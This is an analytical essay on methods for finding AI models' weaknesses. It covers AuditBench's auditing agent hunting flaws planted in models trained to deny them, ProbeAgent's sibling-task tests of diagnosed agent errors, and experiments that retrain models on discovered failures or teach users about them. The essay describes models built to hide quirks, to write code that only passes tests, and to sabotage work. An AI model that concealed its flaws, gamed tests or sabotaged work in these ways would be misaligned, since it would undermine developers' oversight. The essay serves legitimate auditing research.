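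Petri, an earlier Anthropic agent, holds test conversations based on a list of starting scenarios. Giving the auditor Petri's summaries lowered its overall success rate but helped with some behaviours. In 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, the auditor recognized a model that gives in to users who are wrong, compared with 17 without them. For a model that withholds information to protect animals, the number fell from 60 without the summaries to 37 with them. Most of Petri's standard scenarios involve opportunities for sabotage, which has little to do with either behaviour.

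Honesty steering changes the model's activations in a direction that researchers associate with honest answers. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted effort investigating them. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in particular cases. On one model that argues against AI regulation, their features raised the auditor's successes from one to eight out of 16 runs. Text completion and prefilling with prepared inputs each led to 15 successes on the same model, without access to its internal activity.

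### How much depends on the way a flaw was planted

The success rates vary as much with how the models were trained as with which tools the auditor used. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it. The auditor succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest models, which had learned the behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training against admitting it.

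The best tool, text completion with prepared inputs, owes its lead almost entirely to the models trained on documents. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those with weaker training against admissions and 82.6% on those with stronger training. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of reports about its own behaviour will readily produce another when given raw text to continue. The tool therefore exploits the way the researchers planted the flaw, much as EvalTree may have benefited from planted weaknesses that were phrased as skills.

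On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which of their models best resembles a future model with a natural flaw, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model. They also warn that flaws created by such narrow training may leave clearer traces than flaws that develop gradually.

### Evidence that the auditor did not use

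A tool can find the right evidence without helping the auditor reach the right answer. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the auditor never tried it. On the model that writes code only to pass the tests, a sparse autoencoder pointed to features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not check for the cheating.

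Another model becomes more and more excited as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for sycophancy. Johnson and colleagues' students also looked at relevant examples but often settled on the wrong description. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help using their tools.

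### False alarms

AuditBench, like Stringham and colleagues' experiment, gives credit for correct answers without penalizing wrong ones. An auditor that submits nine false guesses and one true one still succeeds, although a developer with the same list would have to investigate all ten. Some of the guesses counted as false may be right, because Llama had its own quirks before anyone altered it. Every model in the test also has a planted behaviour, so the results do not show what the auditor would report about a model without one.

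In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent examined five models. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work without hiding it, and two were harmless. The pair identified all three saboteurs and raised no alarm about the other two models. This is encouraging, but two harmless models are very few. An auditor that wrongly accused 30% of harmless models would still clear both about half the time (0.7² = 49%).

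## Testing whether an agent's diagnosed error happens again

A diagnosis based on a finished trace is a guess about a single run. When an agent computes a result but never saves the report, a model's diagnosis from the trace may be that the agent tends to stop before delivering its work, though it may have done so only once. ProbeAgent, which Huang and colleagues presented in November 2026, tests such a diagnosis by building other tasks that contain the same condition and running the agent on them. If the diagnosis is right, the agent should make the same mistake in those tasks.

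### Building an executable task

Huang and colleagues' earlier system, ProbeLLM, needs only a question and a reference answer to test a language model. ProbeAgent also needs a working environment, such as files or a database that the agent can change, and a program that checks the result. It starts from a benchmark task, called a seed, that the tested agent failed in a first trial. The reference solution must pass the seed's check, and a run that does nothing must fail it.

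GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, then builds a new version of the seed. It may change the setting or the steps, but it must keep the question and the required outcome. Without this rule, the model in one case turned a question about which scientist first predicted thinking machines into an unrelated code-editing task.

Suppose the new task asks the agent to add up the sales in a data file and save the total in a report. ProbeAgent makes three checks before the tested agent tries it:

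- It runs the task with the reference solution, which must pass, and with no action at all, which must fail.
- It confirms that the checker's rules are open to inspection and not hidden in an outside service.
- A second session of the same model reads the instructions and the checker, looking for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions.

A checker that only looks for a file named "report" would pass the first check, because the reference solution creates that file and an agent that does nothing doesn't. The reviewer should notice that an agent could pass by saving an empty file. When a candidate fails a check, the builder can try again, for up to five rounds or 30 minutes in total.

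### Faults in the generated tests

Over 1,451 rounds, the execution check rejected 349 of the builder's candidates and the reviewer rejected another 638, leaving at most 464 (32%) usable. The table lists six of the reviewer's eight types of finding, and a candidate could have more than one.

| Fault | Rounds |
|---|---|
| A shortcut earns a pass without the intended work | 565 |
| The checker does not test the requested outcome | 323 |
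| The checker imposes a requirement that the instructions leave out | 255 |
| The instructions omit a rule needed to solve the task | 220 |
| Nobody could follow the instructions as written | 92 |
| The environment leaks the solution | 51 |

These faults can make a search for failures miss real ones or report false ones. An agent can pass by taking a shortcut instead of doing the work, and a checker can reject good work for not meeting an unstated requirement. Running the reference solution reveals neither fault, because it does the intended work and also meets the unstated requirement.

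Some faulty environments passed all three checks. Huang and colleagues examined a random sample of 20 environments by hand and found that six (30%) had a wrong expected value or an unclear output format. Some checkers, for example, required exact spacing that the instructions didn't specify. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. In a separate classification of 940 recorded failures, only 1.9% were attributed to format problems and 3.1% to the harness. Both results can be right if agents mostly failed the faulty tasks for other reasons, but a 30% fault rate is high for tests meant to determine what an agent got wrong.

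One published failure mode, with 11 supporting failures, may reflect this problem. According to its description, the checker rejects work when the agent leaves an extra or modified file outside a permitted area. This is a weakness of the agent only if the instructions included that rule.

Tests written by people have similar faults. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. A year later, 26 of the 500 tasks in the screened version still had tests that accepted wrong solutions. ProbeAgent's builder is therefore not unusually error-prone, but only another session of the same model screens its work, and that session may miss the same faults.

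### From an explanation to sibling tasks

When the agent fails a task that passed the checks, GPT-5.6-sol reads the trace and explains each error in four parts.

| Part of the explanation | Missing-report example |
|---|---|
| The wrong action or omission | The agent did not save the report |
| The point in the task | After it had computed the total |
| The trigger, or condition under which the error arises | The task requires the agent to deliver its result as a file |
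| The correction | Write the report before stopping |

The trigger makes a prediction possible. ProbeAgent builds "sibling" tasks that keep the trigger but change the domain, data, tools, names or output format. In one sibling, the agent might have to count hospital appointments in a database and save the number as a JSON file. In another, it might have to produce a table of rainfall in a spreadsheet. Each sibling goes through the same three checks.

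The same agent then attempts each sibling, usually three times, and a model judge decides whether the original error recurred. An agent that saves the wrong number of appointments has failed without repeating the error, and an agent that tries to save the file but gets an error message has not repeated it either.

ProbeAgent calculates

recurrence share = siblings in which the error recurred ÷ siblings tested

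A sibling counts once, whether the error appeared in one attempt or in all three. When at least three siblings are tested, the error is an "agent behaviour" if it appeared in two thirds or more of them, "task-specific" if it appeared in none, and "weak" otherwise. With fewer than three, the explanation stays "unverified".

If the agent forgets to save the appointments in one sibling and the rainfall in another, but delivers the file in a third, the error recurs in two thirds of the siblings, which is just enough for a verdict of "agent behaviour". If it forgets only the rainfall, the share is one third and the verdict is "weak".

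### Half of the tested errors did not recur

Huang and colleagues report these results for 239 explanations, of which 119 reached sibling testing before the search budget ran out.

| Outcome | Explanations | Share of the 94 with enough siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Recurred in no sibling | 48 | 51% |
| Recurred weakly | 26 | 28% |
| Met the criterion for an agent behaviour | 20 | 21% |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 | – |

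A model had found evidence in a trace for each of these explanations, but only about one in five predicted the agent's errors in most of the new tasks, and half did not predict them in any. Systems that only read traces would have reported all of the explanations with similar confidence.

Recurrence appears much more common when it is judged by the similarity of failure descriptions. In *DeepEdu-F* (2026), which presents an agent system for education in Vietnam, 115 of 142 failures (81%) resembled at least one later failure when an embedding model compared their descriptions. The agent and tasks were different, so the two results are not directly comparable. Each failure in that run also had many later ones to match, and a match required only similar descriptions. A sibling test gives an error fewer chances to recur and requires the agent to make it again.

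### Why an error may not come back

An error can fail to recur because something about the original task caused it, because the explanation was wrong, because the siblings were badly built, or by chance. The label "task-specific" suggests only the first of these.

An agent that never saved its report, for instance, may have run out of time rather than forgotten the file. Siblings with quicker calculations would then produce no missing files, even if they preserved the supposed trigger. GPT-5.6-sol's record at labelling errors gives some idea of how common such misdiagnoses may be. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a study of agents on reasoning tasks, it agreed with human annotators on 88.0% of decisions about whether a trace contained a given type of error, but its kappa was only 0.54. The annotators agreed with each other about as often, so even people who read a trace carefully may differ about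 what went wrong.

A badly built sibling task may fail to reproduce the trigger. If the original task mentioned the report once, near the beginning, and the sibling ends with a reminder to save the file, the agent may remember only because of the reminder. A faulty checker does less harm here, since the judge looks for the original error in the trace. The judge can also be wrong, and Huang and colleagues report no human check of its decisions.

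Whether a diagnosed error happens again probably depends a lot on chance, because agents are inconsistent even on identical tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. They estimate that one of the agents would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

Omissions like the missing report are particularly erratic. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. Depending on the model, 44% to 89% of the required steps left out in a failed run were carried out in another run of the same task. Many omissions would therefore not recur in a single rerun of the original task, let alone in a new one.

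The next table shows how ProbeAgent's rule handles an error that is equally likely in every attempt, assuming three siblings and three independent attempts at each.

| Chance of the error per attempt | Task-specific | Weak | Agent behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 43% | 18% |
| 30% | 4% | 23% | 73% |

An agent that forgets one file in ten can thus receive any of the three verdicts, even though it is equally likely to make the error in every task. The chance that the error never appears in the nine attempts is 0.9⁹, or 39%. For an error that occurs in 30% of attempts, the chance is 4%. If the siblings are well built, failing to see the error again is therefore good evidence against a frequent error but weak evidence against an occasional one.

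The second row also shows that the rule has a low threshold for recurrence. A sibling counts if at least one of its three attempts is bad, so an error that occurs in 30% of attempts will usually qualify as an agent behaviour. The label does not mean that the agent makes the mistake most of the time. More attempts at the original task would provide a baseline for how often the error occurs when nothing has changed.

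### Recurrence and cause

An error that recurs in most siblings is probably a real tendency of the agent, but the diagnosed trigger may still be wrong. Suppose the explanation is that the agent forgets to save its report after a long calculation. All the siblings contain long calculations, and the agent forgets in two out of three. It might forget just as often after short ones, in which case the length is irrelevant. Testing this requires a second set of siblings without the suspected trigger, and Huang and colleagues report none.

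In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue for a stricter test of explanations that trace a failure to something earlier in the run. A researcher would freeze the agent's environment partway through the task, change only the part of the agent's history thought to have caused the failure, and let the agent continue. This comparison changes one thing, whereas sibling tasks differ from the original in many ways at once.

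It is easy to miss part of a run's state when saving it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment, restored them and had a fixed program continue from each. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when the tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed this error.

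*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a diagnosis by correcting the suspected step and rerunning the agent from there. Over three sets of web research tasks, 49 of 234 corrections (21%) led to success in at least two of three reruns, which the paper counts as validating the diagnosis. It counts 20% as refuted and 53% as inconclusive, often because the agent did not or could not carry out the correction. Running the agent confirmed only a minority of the diagnoses in both *DoVer* and ProbeAgent, but the similar success rates may be a coincidence, since *DoVer* tests whether a correction fixes one run, while ProbeAgent tests whether the error appears elsewhere.

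### Grouping failures by cause

ProbeAgent also looks for errors that different failures share. For each failure, it combines a summary with the cause, correction, trigger and stage of the task, and embeds the resulting text. These texts are all somewhat alike because they describe agent failures, so ProbeAgent subtracts the average embedding before comparing them. It links pairs that are clearly similar, leaves clearly different pairs unlinked, and has a model judge decide many of the cases in between.

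Links can form misleading chains. Suppose one agent saves no report, another saves an empty one and a third saves one with the wrong total. The first failure resembles the second and the second resembles the third, but the first and third have little in common. ProbeAgent therefore requires every group of two or more to satisfy

average similarity within the group − highest similarity between a member and an outsider ≥ margin

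If three failures have pairwise similarities of 0.70, 0.66 and 0.62, the average is 0.66. If the closest failure outside the group has a similarity of 0.63 to one of them, the difference is 0.03, so the group passes when the required margin is 0.02 but not when it is 0.05. When a group does not pass, ProbeAgent removes its weakest links until it splits, then checks each part.

A language model reads the failures in each group and the most similar failures outside it, then describes the group. If the description doesn't fit every failure in the group, or if it fits any of the outside failures the model read, the group is left without a description.

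Huang and colleagues tested the margin rule on 961 failures, withholding a quarter of them to measure accuracy. A model matched each withheld failure to a group's description or to none. If it chose a group, it then judged whether the failure had the same cause as one original member of that group.

| Version | Groups | Agreement on withheld failures |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, with a margin of 0.05 | 505 | 91.8% |
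| No margin rule | 23 | 78.0% |
| One similarity threshold instead of judging pairs | 500 | 92.1% |

Without the rule, 650 of the 961 failures ended up in a single group, so the rule prevents bad merges. A second evaluation gave 91.4% with the rule and 70.7% without it. The model's judgments of individual pairs seem to contribute nothing, since a single threshold did just as well without having the model judge the 7,449 pairs that the full method sent to it.

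The 91.8% agreement is less impressive than it looks because the same model chose the matches and confirmed them, and because the percentage excludes failures that matched no description. A system with very narrow descriptions could leave most new failures unmatched and still score highly.

### Groups with a single failure

ProbeAgent's groups are very narrow. In the main analysis, with a margin of 0.02, it sorted 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and harness into 565 groups. Of these, 361 (64%) contain one failure, 177 contain several from the same combination, and only 27 contain failures from more than one combination. In the set used to test the margin rule, 381 of 505 groups (75%) contain a single failure.

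ProbeAgent wrote descriptions for 536 of the 565 groups, and Huang and colleagues call all of them failure-mode descriptions. At least two of the 29 groups without a description contain more than one failure, so at least 334 of the 536 descriptions (62%) are each based on a single failure. A failure pattern needs at least two failures that share something. Most of ProbeAgent's "failure modes" are therefore detailed accounts of individual errors, which may or may not be part of a pattern.

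Sibling tests could show whether a diagnosed error happens again, but 404 of the 565 groups have no linked sibling test. ProbeAgent also sorts failures on sibling tasks together with the other failures, so an error that recurred on those tasks should normally have produced a group of at least two failures.

The margin rule favors groups of one because it compares an average within the group with the single closest failure outside, and it exempts groups of one. Collecting more failures may not help much, because a larger collection is more likely to contain a failure close to the group but outside it.

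Even the larger groups may be less general than they seem, because several failures in a group can come from variations on the same task. In a breakdown covering 16 of the 22 combinations, five seed tasks accounted for about 94% of the groups, and one banking customer-service task accounted for 162.

### Narrow groups against eight categories

Huang and colleagues compared ProbeAgent's groups with eight fixed categories, such as incomplete work, instruction violations and verification failures. Of the same 961 failures, 264 fell into the "incomplete" category, and ProbeAgent spread those 264 over 163 groups. They take this as evidence that ProbeAgent distinguishes errors that a broad category combines.

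Some of the distinctions are useful. One group contains five runs in which the agent kept planning a necessary call but never made it. Another contains four runs that ended while the agent was still doing research and had not created a file. "Incomplete" describes both groups, but a developer might fix the first by prompting the agent to act and the second by having it save a draft early.

However, the number of groups is poor evidence, because a method that put every failure in its own group would have produced 264 groups from the 264 failures and seemed to make even finer distinctions. ProbeAgent is not far from that extreme, with an average of 1.6 failures per group. The eight categories covered all but five of the 961 failures, and a developer can count how often an agent's failures fall into each. Hardly any of ProbeAgent's groups are large enough for such a count to be very informative.

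Two human annotators tested whether the descriptions were accurate. Huang and colleagues drew 30 withheld failures at random from those that had matched a description. They paired each failure with that description and another from a similar group, without telling the annotators which was which. One annotator accepted 28 of the 30 matched descriptions and the other accepted 26, an average of 90.0%. Each correctly rejected 25 of the 30 alternatives, or 83.3%. With 30 failures, the true acceptance rate could be from about 74% to 97%.

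This is better evidence than the model's agreement with itself, and the rejections show that the descriptions are too specific to fit every failure. Some of the alternatives that annotators did not reject may also have been correct, since two groups this narrow can easily describe the same error. But the annotators worked from the same trace and checker's feedback as GPT-5.6-sol, so they could confirm that an agent stopped without saving its report, but not that it would do so again.

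## Do the findings help developers and users?

A list of a model's weaknesses can be accurate but of little use. Developers want to use it to improve the model, and users want to use it to judge when not to trust the model. Researchers have tested whether such lists help developers by training models on the weaknesses that a search found, and whether they help users by teaching people about those weaknesses.

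### Training on EvalTree's weaknesses

Zeng and colleagues ran EvalTree on Llama 3.1 8B's MATH results with a threshold of 40% and found nine weaknesses. GPT-4o mini then wrote and solved 128 new problems, each for a weakness picked at random from the list, or about 14 per weakness. The researchers trained Llama on these problems and solutions. They did the same for DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B, a small programming model, on DS-1000, a benchmark of data science tasks in Python, where EvalTree identified five weaknesses.

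Averaged over five training runs, Llama's score on held-out problems rose from 48.7% to 52.4%, and DeepSeek-Coder's rose from 29.2% to 36.9%. For comparison, GPT-4o mini also wrote 128 problems from a general description of what the benchmark covers. On MATH, EvalTree's data raised the score 2.5 times as much as this generic data did, which implies that the generic data added about 1.5 points. EvalTree's data also raised scores more than equally large sets guided by TextDiff and QualEval, and slightly more than problems taken directly from the benchmark.

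All the training sets were the same size, and GPT-4o mini wrote all the solutions. EvalTree's lead over the generic data therefore can't come from extra training or from copying GPT-4o mini's way of setting out solutions. But the two sets differed in more than their aim. GPT-4o mini received the same broad description 128 times for the generic set but nine specific ones for EvalTree's, which may have led to more varied problems. Each prompt also included five example questions, which for EvalTree came from the weak group, and these examples alone might have produced much of the benefit.

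TextDiff and QualEval are a better comparison in this respect because they also supplied nine descriptions with matching examples. But their descriptions were broader, so EvalTree may have done better because its descriptions were more specific, whether or not they identified the right weaknesses.

The result on MATH is also less precise than its published standard error of 0.28 points suggests, because that figure covers only the variation between training runs. The test has 1,000 problems, so a single score has a standard error of 1.6 points by Miller's formula. Comparing models on the same problems reduces this uncertainty, but EvalTree's lead over the generic data is still only about 22 problems. When Zeng and colleagues built the tree with a different clustering method, Llama did slightly better, at 52.9%, while DeepSeek-Coder reached only 33.4%.

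### Training on ProbeLLM's failures

Huang and colleagues trained two models on failures that ProbeLLM found. They also included questions the models had answered correctly, to keep the models from forgetting what they already knew. The models attempted each question eight times, and GPT-5.2 rewarded the right answers.

On a test set of failures found by ProbeLLM, both models improved as the training set grew to between 150 and 200 examples, then did slightly worse with more. Huang and colleagues suspect that the larger sets contained too many similar failures. Scores on ordinary benchmark questions stayed about the same, so the training did no obvious damage. The lack of improvement on those questions is unsurprising if the failures are narrow.

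The gain on the failures is hard to interpret because the experiment has no comparison with untargeted data. Even without training, a model may correctly answer some previously failed questions on a second try, but that cannot explain why the gain grew with the number of examples. A more serious problem is that the training and test questions came from the same kind of search and GPT-5.2 graded both, so the models may have learned what sort of answer GPT-5.2 accepts. ProbeLLM's local search also produces small variations on earlier questions, so near copies could end up in both sets.

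Training a model on only some of the failure patterns would help to show whether the training repairs particular weaknesses. If the model improved as much on the patterns left out as on those it was trained on, it would have learned something general about ProbeLLM's questions instead.

### Training on AuditDM's questions and pictures

Liu and colleagues retrained two vision-language models with AuditDM. For PaliGemma2-3B, the auditor made one new example for every example in a benchmark's training set. The researchers then trained the model on the originals and the new examples that passed filtering. Scores rose on all eight benchmarks. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, the model's score rose from 76.0% to 85.3%, just above the 28B version's 84.6%.

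The baseline had only the original data, so this comparison does not separate the benefit of targeting weaknesses from the benefit of up to twice as much data. The 28B version had no extra data either, so the result does not show that a small model with targeted training beats a large one given the same extra data.

The experiment on Gemma3-4B has a better control. Liu and colleagues collected 1.3 million images, used the auditor to produce questions and altered images from them, trained Gemma on the results, and repeated the process once. In the control, they trained Gemma on the same images without the auditor, and an untrained copy of Gemma wrote questions for images that had none. The table gives percentage scores on five of the eight benchmarks. MMBench and SEED-Bench test general image understanding, MMMU has college-level questions, RealWorldQA uses everyday scenes, and POPE tests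 whether a model reports objects that are not there.

| Benchmark | Before training | Same images, no auditor | AuditDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 67.6 | 69.6 | 75.0 |
| SEED-Bench | 65.7 | 66.9 | 72.9 |
| MMMU | 39.6 | 40.5 | 45.2 |
| RealWorldQA | 54.5 | 56.3 | 61.4 |
| POPE | 85.1 | 84.2 | 85.5 |

Over the seven benchmarks that use a percentage scale, the control gained 0.9 points on average and AuditDM gained 5.6. This is strong evidence that the gain did not come from the choice of images or from extra training as such. (The paper's introduction gives 73.8 for MMBench instead of 75.0.)

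But the auditor's data also differed from the control's in other ways. It included newly generated and edited pictures. Its answers probably came from the reference models, so Gemma may have gained by learning from better models. The auditor's questions were also harder, and hard questions might help any model, whatever its weaknesses. To test this last possibility, researchers could train Gemma on questions from an auditor that had learned to find a different model's failures.

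Liu and colleagues also found that a search can reveal more weaknesses without producing better training data. Completely new pictures exposed a wider range of weaknesses than edited ones. But on GQA, a test of questions about photographs, training PaliGemma2-3B on edited pictures gave a slightly higher score (67.2% against 66.9%). On AI2D, a test of questions about diagrams, adding more of the new pictures made the model worse, probably because the image generator draws poor diagrams.

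### What a gain says about the description

A higher score after training on data aimed at a reported weakness shows that the data was useful, but it doesn't show that the weakness was described correctly. Suppose a model often fails to convert miles to kilometres, and a discovery system reports that it is weak at "problems about travel". A language model asked for new travel problems will write many that mix miles and kilometres. Training on them will teach the model to convert units, and its score will go up even though the description was wrong.

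In the ProbeLLM and AuditDM experiments, the models learned from individual questions and pictures, not from the descriptions that a language model gave to the groups of failures. The gains are therefore no evidence that those descriptions are accurate. Only EvalTree's descriptions helped determine what the training data contained.

The most useful addition to EvalTree's experiment would be a set of problems based on randomly chosen groups. A researcher would pick nine nodes from the same tree, similar in size to the weak ones but chosen without looking at the model's scores, and have GPT-4o mini write 128 problems from their descriptions and examples. The researcher would need to repeat this with several random draws, because one might hit real weaknesses by luck. Finding the weaknesses would have contributed something only if the weak groups helped more than the random ones.

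Testing the wording of the descriptions would take a further experiment, in which the researcher keeps the example questions from the weak groups but swaps in descriptions from other groups. Measuring each skill before and after training would also help, because if a description is correct, the skill it names should improve the most.

An older experiment, by Cheng and colleagues in 2024, comes fairly close to the first of these comparisons. They trained several models on about 1,000 examples each from AutoDetect, which raised Llama 2 7B's score on school mathematics, for example, from 18.9% to 25.9%. Llama 2 7B improved clearly less when trained on questions AutoDetect had written while testing GPT-3.5-turbo than on questions written while testing Llama itself. The same system produced both sets, so the difference suggests that a model benefits from data aimed at its own weaknesses. But AutoDetect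 makes its questions harder until the tested model fails, so the questions written for GPT-3.5-turbo may have been too hard for Llama 2 7B to learn from.

All these experiments also relied on other, mostly stronger models to supply or grade the answers. The developer of a leading model may have no stronger model to use. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that AutoDetect becomes less effective when the tested model is as good as the models testing it. Programs that check answers could do some of the grading in mathematics and programming.

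### Teaching people when not to trust a model

People often trust language models too much. Stringham and colleagues suggest that someone who has seen a model write poems will not expect it to fail at simple arithmetic. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues tried to correct such expectations by finding failure patterns with IntegrAI and teaching them to users. Stringham and colleagues report that the teaching made people more accurate at classifying images with the help of an image-recognition model, but not at answering MMLU questions with the help of GPT-3.5-turbo.

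Stringham and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor measure of what people learned. Suppose a model gets 40% of abstract algebra questions right, and a user who knows no algebra has learned to distrust it there. If the user guesses among four options instead, they will be right 25% of the time. Their accuracy falls by 15 percentage points even though the lesson was correct and they applied it.

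The same example shows why the null result still matters. At the error-ratio threshold used by Stringham and colleagues, the model is still right two times out of three. A warning therefore improves the final answer only for people who have a more accurate way to get it, such as looking it up. Stringham and colleagues recognize this as an open problem.

Their own study tested whether people could predict when the model would fail. Twenty participants looked at 20 MMLU questions and recorded whether they would use the model for each one, would not use it or were uncertain. They then learned descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, practised with feedback, and repeated the task on the same questions. Mozannar and colleagues had used the same descriptions.

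After the teaching, 18 of the 20 participants scored higher. A difference this large would be very unlikely if teaching and repetition had no effect on average (p = 0.0009). The average gain was 0.88 times the standard deviation of the gains (the effect size). Participants without a graduate-level background in computer science gained 20 percentage points on average, and those with one gained 11.

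Both studies taught the same descriptions, so poor descriptions cannot fully explain the earlier null result. Poor descriptions may still have limited the gain, because IntegrAI did badly in the test of recovering known patterns.

Part of the gain may come from the scoring. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the descriptions, and the correct answer was that none applied. Participants scored zero on these questions before the teaching, when they had no descriptions to compare them with, and 63% afterwards. If the overall scores include these questions, this rise adds about 16 points to the total and could account for most of the improvement.

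### Where the teaching made predictions worse

Participants' accuracy rose in nine subjects, stayed the same in one and fell in four. The table shows some of the largest changes in both directions.

| Subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| High-school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
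| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Stringham and colleagues think that participants applied descriptions to questions the descriptions did not fit. One description covered questions related to sociology, where the model tends to succeed. Participants seem to have extended it to moral scenarios, where they predicted failure in 16 answers before the teaching and only three afterwards. Another description covered mathematics and quantitative calculation, where the model tends to fail, and participants may have extended it to statistics and machine learning. The descriptions mention eight of the nine subjects that improved and none of the four that got worse.

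This explanation is plausible, though some of the figures rest on few answers. The figure for moral scenarios rests on about 25, since 16 is 64% of 25. If the explanation is right, a description can be true of the questions it came from and still mislead people about similar ones. Moral scenarios are the clearest case, because participants predicted the model much better before they learned anything about it. Some of these mistakes might be prevented by descriptions that also state where a weakness stops, which ProbeLLM tries to produce from near misses. Nobody in this study tested such descriptions.

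### How far the study's result extends

The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, recruited through the researchers' network. They may have tried harder than strangers would, or guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Stringham and colleagues had first tried paid workers from the website Prolific, but many gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task. Even after rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six participants to have understood them, so ordinary users might get less from the same lesson.

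Scores could also have risen because participants saw the same questions twice, which gave them time to reconsider their answers and get used to the task. A control group that spent the same time on something else would have shown how much people improve without teaching. A group taught made-up patterns would have been an even better comparison, for the same reason that randomly chosen groups would be in EvalTree's experiment.

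The missing control group matters less for the changes within individual subjects, because practice alone would hardly raise accuracy on global facts from 13% to 87% while lowering it on moral scenarios from 64% to 12%. The descriptions almost certainly changed what people expected of the model. It is much less certain that they improved people's predictions overall, and the study did not test whether people then got more answers right.

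Such lessons also go out of date. Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM and found 16 groups of failures in GPT-3.5-turbo, the model used in both teaching studies, but only five in GPT-5.2. Users would need new lessons whenever a new model failed on different things, and Stringham and colleagues' study took participants up to 75 minutes.

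## What failure patterns add to an overall score, and what they cannot replace

People who test a model usually want to know how often it fails, whether it is better than another model, or what to fix. An overall score can show the first two if the benchmark resembles real use. Failure patterns mainly help with the third, though researchers sometimes use them for the other two.

Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, argue that each of these decisions needs different evidence. One confirmed failure can justify a repair even if nobody knows how common it is. For example, a developer should act if a model gives usable help with building a chemical weapon even once. Comparing two models requires testing both under the same conditions. Estimating a failure rate requires deciding which uses count, sampling them fairly and recording both successes and failures.

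### Why a search cannot give a failure rate

A system such as ProbeLLM picks tests because the model is likely to fail them, so the share of failed tests depends heavily on how good the search is. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) gives a formula for a search that takes a share ε of its tests from natural conditions and the rest from cases that another model predicts will fail:

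failure rate in the search = ε × natural failure rate + (1 − ε) × precision

Precision is the share of predicted failures that turn out to be real. With a natural failure rate of 1%, a precision of 60% and ε at 0.1, the search yields a failure rate of 54.1%. If the natural rate doubled to 2% at the same precision, the search would yield 54.2%. Someone who saw only these two results would hardly notice that the system had become twice as unreliable.

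A high failure rate within a pattern is also a poor guide to how much the pattern matters overall, because the pattern may be rare. Suppose a company's chatbot gets 80% of questions about refunds in two currencies wrong, but these make up only 0.1% of customers' questions. Fixing them all would lower the overall error rate by just 0.08 percentage points (0.8 × 0.1%). If the chatbot gets another kind of question wrong only 10% of the time, but that kind makes up 20% of customers' questions, fixing those errors would lower the rate by 2 points. A search for patterns with high failure rates would probably report the refund questions and could easily miss the larger problem.

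The refund errors may still deserve attention. If the chatbot received a million questions a day, it would give 800 wrong answers about refunds each day. An overall score would probably not reveal this, since a random sample of 1,000 customer questions has a 37% chance of containing no question of this kind (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

### Correcting for real use

If the company knows how common each kind of question is, it can correct the search's failure rate by giving each test a weight:

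weight = group's share of real use ÷ group's share of the tests

Suppose it tests 500 refund questions and 500 others, and the chatbot gets 5% of the others wrong. The chatbot fails 400 refund questions and 25 others, or 42.5% of the tests. The weight is 0.1 ÷ 50, or 0.002, for a refund question and 99.9 ÷ 50, or 1.998, for any other. The weighted number of failures is 400 × 0.002 + 25 × 1.998, or about 51 out of 1,000, an overall error rate of 5.1%.

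This works only if the tests in each group resemble the questions customers ask. ProbeLLM searches for difficult questions on every topic, so even weighting its topics correctly would give too high an error rate. The company also needs a random sample of real questions to estimate each group's share. For a group that makes up 0.1% of use, 10,000 questions would contain about ten examples, and a count of ten is compatible with a true share between 0.05% and 0.18%. Palia and colleagues add that privacy rules may limit access to such data.

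*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to outputs. It samples from an altered model that fails more often than the model of interest, and weights each failure by the probability that the model of interest would write that output, divided by the probability that the altered model would. The estimate is right on average if the altered model can produce every kind of failure. But it varies widely when a few failures have most of the total weight, and a sample of practical size can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces. The study therefore uses this estimate only to check another one. ProbeLLM's failures would be harder to weight this way, because nobody knows how likely a real user is to ask each of its questions.

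### Do weaker models fail in more ways?

Huang and colleagues also compared how many failure clusters they found with ProbeLLM and with existing benchmarks. For DeepSeek-V3.2, they found ten with ProbeLLM and four with the benchmarks. Multiplying the number of clusters by their average size gives the number of failures in them.

| Model | Benchmarks: clusters | Benchmarks: failures in clusters | ProbeLLM: clusters | ProbeLLM: failures in clusters |
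|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 121 | 10 | 108 |
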